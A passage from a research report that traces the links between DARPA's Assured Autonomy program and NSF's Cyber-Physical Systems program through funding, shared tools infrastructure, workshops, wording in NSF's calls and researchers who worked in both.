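| Confidence monitoring (Ruchkin and colleagues) | None | Contract FA8750-18-C-0090 | Army Research Office, Office of Naval Research |

Funding acknowledgments don't specify who paid for which part of the work, and they rarely give amounts. A grant may have covered most of a project or only one student's summer salary.

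Funding acknowledgments can also differ between versions of the same work. The preprint of the NNV paper by Tran and colleagues has no funding statement, while the published version credits DARPA, the Air Force and two NSF grants. One grant came from NSF's Formal Methods in the Field program and the other, labeled "SHF", from its program on software and hardware foundations. The entry for Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio* on the DARPA program's tools portal credits Assured Autonomy with supporting the work "in part" and names no other funder.

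### Results against DARPA's targets

DARPA's January 2020 article does not compare the Phase 1 results with the illustrative targets from Neema's 2017 briefing. It gives no figures for the size of the systems the tools could handle, the computing load of the monitors or the number of physical trials saved. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world, and that Phase 2 would focus on making it more mature and scalable. The teams' final technical reports to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which Penn's papers credit alongside DARPA, would be the natural place to look for a fuller comparison.

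Neema's Phase 1 target for design tools was 20 system dimensions. Among the published examples, NNV's cruise-control model has six (the position, speed and acceleration of each car), and the underwater vehicle model used by Ruchkin and colleagues has eight. But the researchers may have chosen small examples because they were easier to explain, so these examples do not show that the program missed its target.

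ALC also set a target for its verification tools, which were supposed to handle networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier, in an acceptable time, such as under 60 minutes at the design stage. Tran and colleagues report that NNV could analyze VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19, which have more than 100 million parameters, but their paper doesn't say how long this took. The analysis checked only whether small changes to an image could change the network's answer, which is simpler than checking whether a vehicle relying on that answer would stay safe. NNV did follow the vehicle's motion in the cruise-control system, but the network there had only 100 neurons.

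## Did the two programs create an assured autonomy research community?

NSF CPS and Assured Autonomy helped build a research community, but they did not create the field on their own. Researchers from the two programs shared a web platform, some meetings and, over time, a vocabulary. NASA and Johns Hopkins University had their own efforts. As late as 2020, the organizers of an NSF-funded workshop series concluded that nobody had organized a community around the problem.

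### A DARPA portal on NSF's platform

The strongest link between the two programs is shared infrastructure. DARPA's research teams published their software through the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which runs on CPS-VO, the platform NSF set up for its CPS researchers.

CPS-VO started as a place to store and share information. It is becoming a place to collaborate, run simulations and teach, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. In 2015, NSF required every Frontier project, which receive its largest grants, to have a plan for sharing results and testbeds through CPS-VO, and it kept the rule in 2017. The rule almost certainly applied to Berkeley's VeHICaL project.

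NSF at first invited proposals to run CPS-VO but later told applicants it no longer wanted new ones. Vanderbilt University lists Jonathan Sprinkle as principal investigator of the CPS-VO award, CNS-2151500, and Janos Sztipanovits as co-investigator. Sprinkle was one of the program directors NSF named as contacts for its 2018 CPS call, and Sztipanovits was a co-investigator on ALC, Vanderbilt's project for DARPA.

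The award may make Sztipanovits another person who worked in both programs. But the award number does not show whether the CPS program funded the award, and Vanderbilt gives no dates.

The portal gives engineers "design studios", online workspaces for building and testing a system. The ALC studio, for example, is for systems with learning-enabled components. An engineer logs in, draws a model of the system, runs the analysis and gets a report. CPS-VO provides the software for each step and keeps track of versions and the other software a tool needs, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021). DARPA's teams added documentation, video demonstrations and worked examples. Outside researchers can connect their own verification tools to the studios.

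This arrangement probably saved DARPA from building its own platform, and it made the program's tools available to NSF's researchers. It does not show that the agencies planned the work together, because the same NSF infrastructure also supports a cybersecurity research group, a forum for another NSF program and a project on biological threats. Vanderbilt was home to CPS-VO and was also a DARPA performer, so the choice may simply have been convenient. It is unclear whether DARPA paid for the hosting or how many people used the tools.

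### Meetings, a conference and a competition

NSF's twelfth annual meeting of CPS investigators took place in November 2022, around the time Assured Autonomy was finishing, and included a session on the design, verification and certification of autonomous systems. The session's organizers, Nuzzo, Carlone and Wei, asked in *Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) what would speed up the certification of critical systems that use AI. The Collins team had raised the same problem in its work for DARPA.

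Two of the five speakers came from Berkeley, and the others came from Georgia Tech, the University of Colorado and Raytheon's research center. Hazem Torfah, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, spoke about learning the conditions in which a system can operate safely, expressed so that a monitor can check them, which is close to DARPA's idea of conditional evidence. Another talk covered "predictive runtime assurance". The session shows that NSF's investigators were working on the same problems as DARPA's teams, but the organizers did not credit the DARPA program with putting those problems on the agenda.

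CPS-VO's *NSF-PIRE Workshop on Assured CPS Autonomy for 3D Urban Transportation* (2021) shows a more direct connection. It lists a talk by Xenofon Koutsoukos on "assurance monitoring in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems". Koutsoukos was a co-investigator on ALC, which had developed assurance monitors for DARPA, and the talk's title uses DARPA's term for the systems. The audience was different, though. The workshop was about drones and air taxis in cities, and other speakers discussed fairness and the future use of urban airspace. PIRE is an NSF program for international research partnerships, so the workshop's name suggests that its NSF funding came from outside the CPS program.

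The International Conference on Assured Autonomy held its third meeting in 2024. Its *Call for Papers*, posted on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, has a heading for supporters but no names in the text beneath it. The portal is a DARPA program's website, but the posting is not evidence that DARPA founded or paid for the conference. Most of the rest of the page is placeholder Latin text, which suggests that nobody was maintaining the portal very carefully.

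The conference's topics overlap with DARPA's research. They include monitoring during operation, safe learning and "neuro-symbolic learning and reasoning for assured, resilient autonomy". That last phrase is very close to the name of DARPA's Assured Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program. But the organizers also wanted papers on privacy, ethics and data poisoning, which were not among Assured Autonomy's four technical areas.

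VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, connects Vanderbilt's DARPA work with NSF's Formal Methods in the Field program. The 2021 competition report credits the NSF program, and one of the organizers is Taylor Johnson, whose group built NNV.

### Did DARPA change what NSF asked for?

NSF's calls for proposals changed a great deal over the decade. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, between the 2017 and 2018 calls.

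| NSF CPS call | Verification and autonomy | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | How to certify very large systems quickly, with far fewer tests | Not among the listed research areas |
| 2016 | "CPS Autonomy" is a research area of its own | Not among the listed research areas |
| 2017 | How to combine checks at design time with checks in real time | Not among the listed research areas |
| 2018 and 2019 | What verification means for autonomous systems that learn from experience | How to reconcile machine learning with formal methods |
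| 2021 | The same question | Machine learning is a core research area, including learning in real time for control |
| 2025 | Formal methods for assuring systems, including those that contain AI | Safe learning is a research area |

The timing fits the idea that DARPA influenced NSF. In its first call after the announcement, NSF wrote that AI and machine learning were challenging traditional ideas in CPS research. It then asked almost the same question that DARPA had just built a program around, and repeated it in 2019. By 2021, NSF had added machine learning to the program's core research areas and was encouraging new ways to combine learning from data with models of the physical system.

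However, the 2018 question about systems that "learn from their experiences" could easily have come from within NSF. *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* (2016), an NSF call for a separate program, offered about $16.5 million for research on physical systems that "learn from their own experiences" and recognize their own limits, such as a self-driving car that can detect when conditions are unsuitable for driving itself. Proposals were due in December 2016, eight months before DARPA's announcement. David Corman, a program director for NSF CPS, was also one of the contacts for S&AS.

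NSF may also have been ahead of DARPA on continual assurance. In 2016, NSF asked what research would make autonomous systems dependable in uncertain environments. In its call for early 2017, it newly emphasized verifying autonomous systems rapidly and in real time, and asked how to combine this with verification at design time. DARPA proposed the same combination that August. DARPA may have reached the idea independently, since Neema had been at the agency since July 2016 and may already have been planning his program.

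The two programs more likely responded to the same developments than borrowed from each other. NSF's calls do not cite Assured Autonomy. Neural networks were improving quickly, companies were putting them into cars, and researchers who had spent years verifying conventional control software could see that their methods would not work on neural networks. Many of these researchers dealt with both agencies.

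In 2023 NSF opened another separate program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and one of its program officers was a CPS program director. The name resembles DARPA's term "learning-enabled components", but that term was in wider use by then, as Koutsoukos's talk shows, so the name is at most a sign that DARPA's vocabulary had spread.

### Researchers who moved into NSF

There is better evidence of influence through people. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program* (Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, 2025) introduced a new version of the CPS program to applicants in August 2025. Two of its three presenters had worked on Assured Autonomy research. Abhishek Dubey was a co-investigator on Vanderbilt's ALC project, and Oleg Sokolsky co-authored the Penn paper, partly funded by the DARPA contract, on monitoring the assumptions behind safety proofs.

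Researchers from two of DARPA's main university teams later explained to applicants what NSF wanted. They listed topics such as safe learning and formal methods for assurance and trust, including in systems that contain AI. They did not write the agenda alone, and both had long worked on cyber-physical systems, so their expertise did not come only from DARPA. Still, their involvement is a more concrete route for influence than similar wording in two documents.

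DARPA also kept part of the community together, since three of the Assured Autonomy organizations returned for ANSR. NSF now lists "neuro-symbolic" AI among its interests too and already funds Ruchkin's project in that area. These are signs of a continuing research network, although neurosymbolic AI has a long history outside both programs.

### "No organized community response"

The strongest evidence that there was no assured autonomy research community comes from researchers who tried to organize one. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists develop new research agendas, held three workshops on assured autonomy in 2019 and 2020. The first covered the problems, the second existing research, and the third a draft of the conclusions.

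Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) wrote in their final report, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, that there was "no organized community response, and no national research program searching for answers". An NSF grant supported the report, and DARPA's program was then more than two years into its research.

The organizers almost certainly knew about DARPA's program. In *Panel Summaries and Notes*, their notes from the October 2019 workshop, Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues gave it as an example of defense research on new approaches to assurance, but only in passing, after two technical standards. They wrote more about HACMS, an older DARPA program in which researchers had made an unmanned Boeing aircraft more secure against hacking.

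The list of participants helps to explain the verdict. More than 70 people attended at least one workshop, but none came from Vanderbilt or Berkeley, and none is listed under DARPA. There were some connections to the two programs:

- Darren Cofer came from Rockwell Collins, part of the company whose team worked on Assured Autonomy.
- Rahul Mangharam came from Penn, though he has no confirmed role in the DARPA program.
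- William Martin came from the NSA and may be the man who later led Assured Autonomy.
- Ralph Wachter, a program director for NSF CPS, attended two of the workshops and helped with the report.

A meeting without the main university teams was likely to underestimate how well those teams were organized.

The organizers also had a much broader field in mind than DARPA, for which assurance mostly meant evidence that a vehicle would behave safely and correctly. Topcu and colleagues included privacy, ethics, law, education and the effects on workers. They cited a survey of 132 people about training for aerospace autonomy, in which academics ranked machine learning as the most important subject, while industry and government put more weight on safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification. No single program for verification tools could have covered all of this. The report was also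 a case for new money, since its main recommendation was a national network of institutes.

The verdict still deserves considerable weight, because a group that included NASA, the Air Force, the Navy and several leading universities would have been unlikely to overlook a well-known community. By 2020 the two programs had produced research teams that knew one another's work, but not an organized national community.

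The workshops and DARPA had largely agreed on the technical approach. Topcu and colleagues recommended that engineers "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design", and DARPA's plan for continual assurance was almost identical. The agreement may reflect DARPA's influence, or it may be that experienced engineers tend to reach this answer when a system keeps changing after they have tested it.

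### Other origins of the field

Some workshop participants came from institutions with their own programs. Cara LaPointe, who attended all three workshops, and Anton Dahbura represented the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Ashley Llorens of the university's Applied Physics Laboratory was one of the organizers. Johns Hopkins was using the name "assured autonomy" for an institute while DARPA's program was still in its early phases. The University of York in England also had a program on assuring autonomous systems.

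NASA had already used the phrase in its section of the 2015 NSF call, where it also asked for research on "trusted systems" in aviation, including tools to monitor and improve a system's trustworthiness while it operated. This part of the agenda therefore reached NSF's researchers without DARPA's help.

### The agenda and the money now

NSF's current program covers much of what DARPA set out to do in 2017. On its program page, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, the agency invites work on AI-enabled autonomy, safe learning and the assurance of systems that integrate AI. It has also added quantum algorithms and "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. The 2024 conference organizers had already gone further by asking for papers on the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Such models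 are much harder to analyze than the small cruise-control network that Vanderbilt checked.

By 2025 NSF had spent about $856 million on 1,424 CPS awards, according to Dubey and colleagues, or roughly $600,000 each. That year it merged the program with Smart and Connected Communities, a program on technology for cities and towns, and moved both into a general call for computing research. The new program has one track for foundational research and another for work that starts from a community's needs. CPS-VO's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program Overview Slides* (2025) announced the change, so NSF's researchers still get program news through the platform that hosted DARPA's tools.

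Each project can now receive at most $1 million over up to four years, and NSF discourages budgets above $300,000 in any year. An investigator may submit only two proposals in 12 months across the computing directorate's core programs. NSF has also dropped the special requirements of its earlier CPS calls, which would include any remaining duty to share results through CPS-VO.

The limit on project size matters most for work like Berkeley's. The new program has no equivalent of the Frontier grant that paid for VeHICaL, so a team that wanted to develop a language like Scenic, build testing tools around it and try them on real cars would have to combine several smaller grants or find another sponsor. NSF still collaborates on CPS with the Federal Highway Administration and an agricultural research agency, but it does not list DARPA as a partner.
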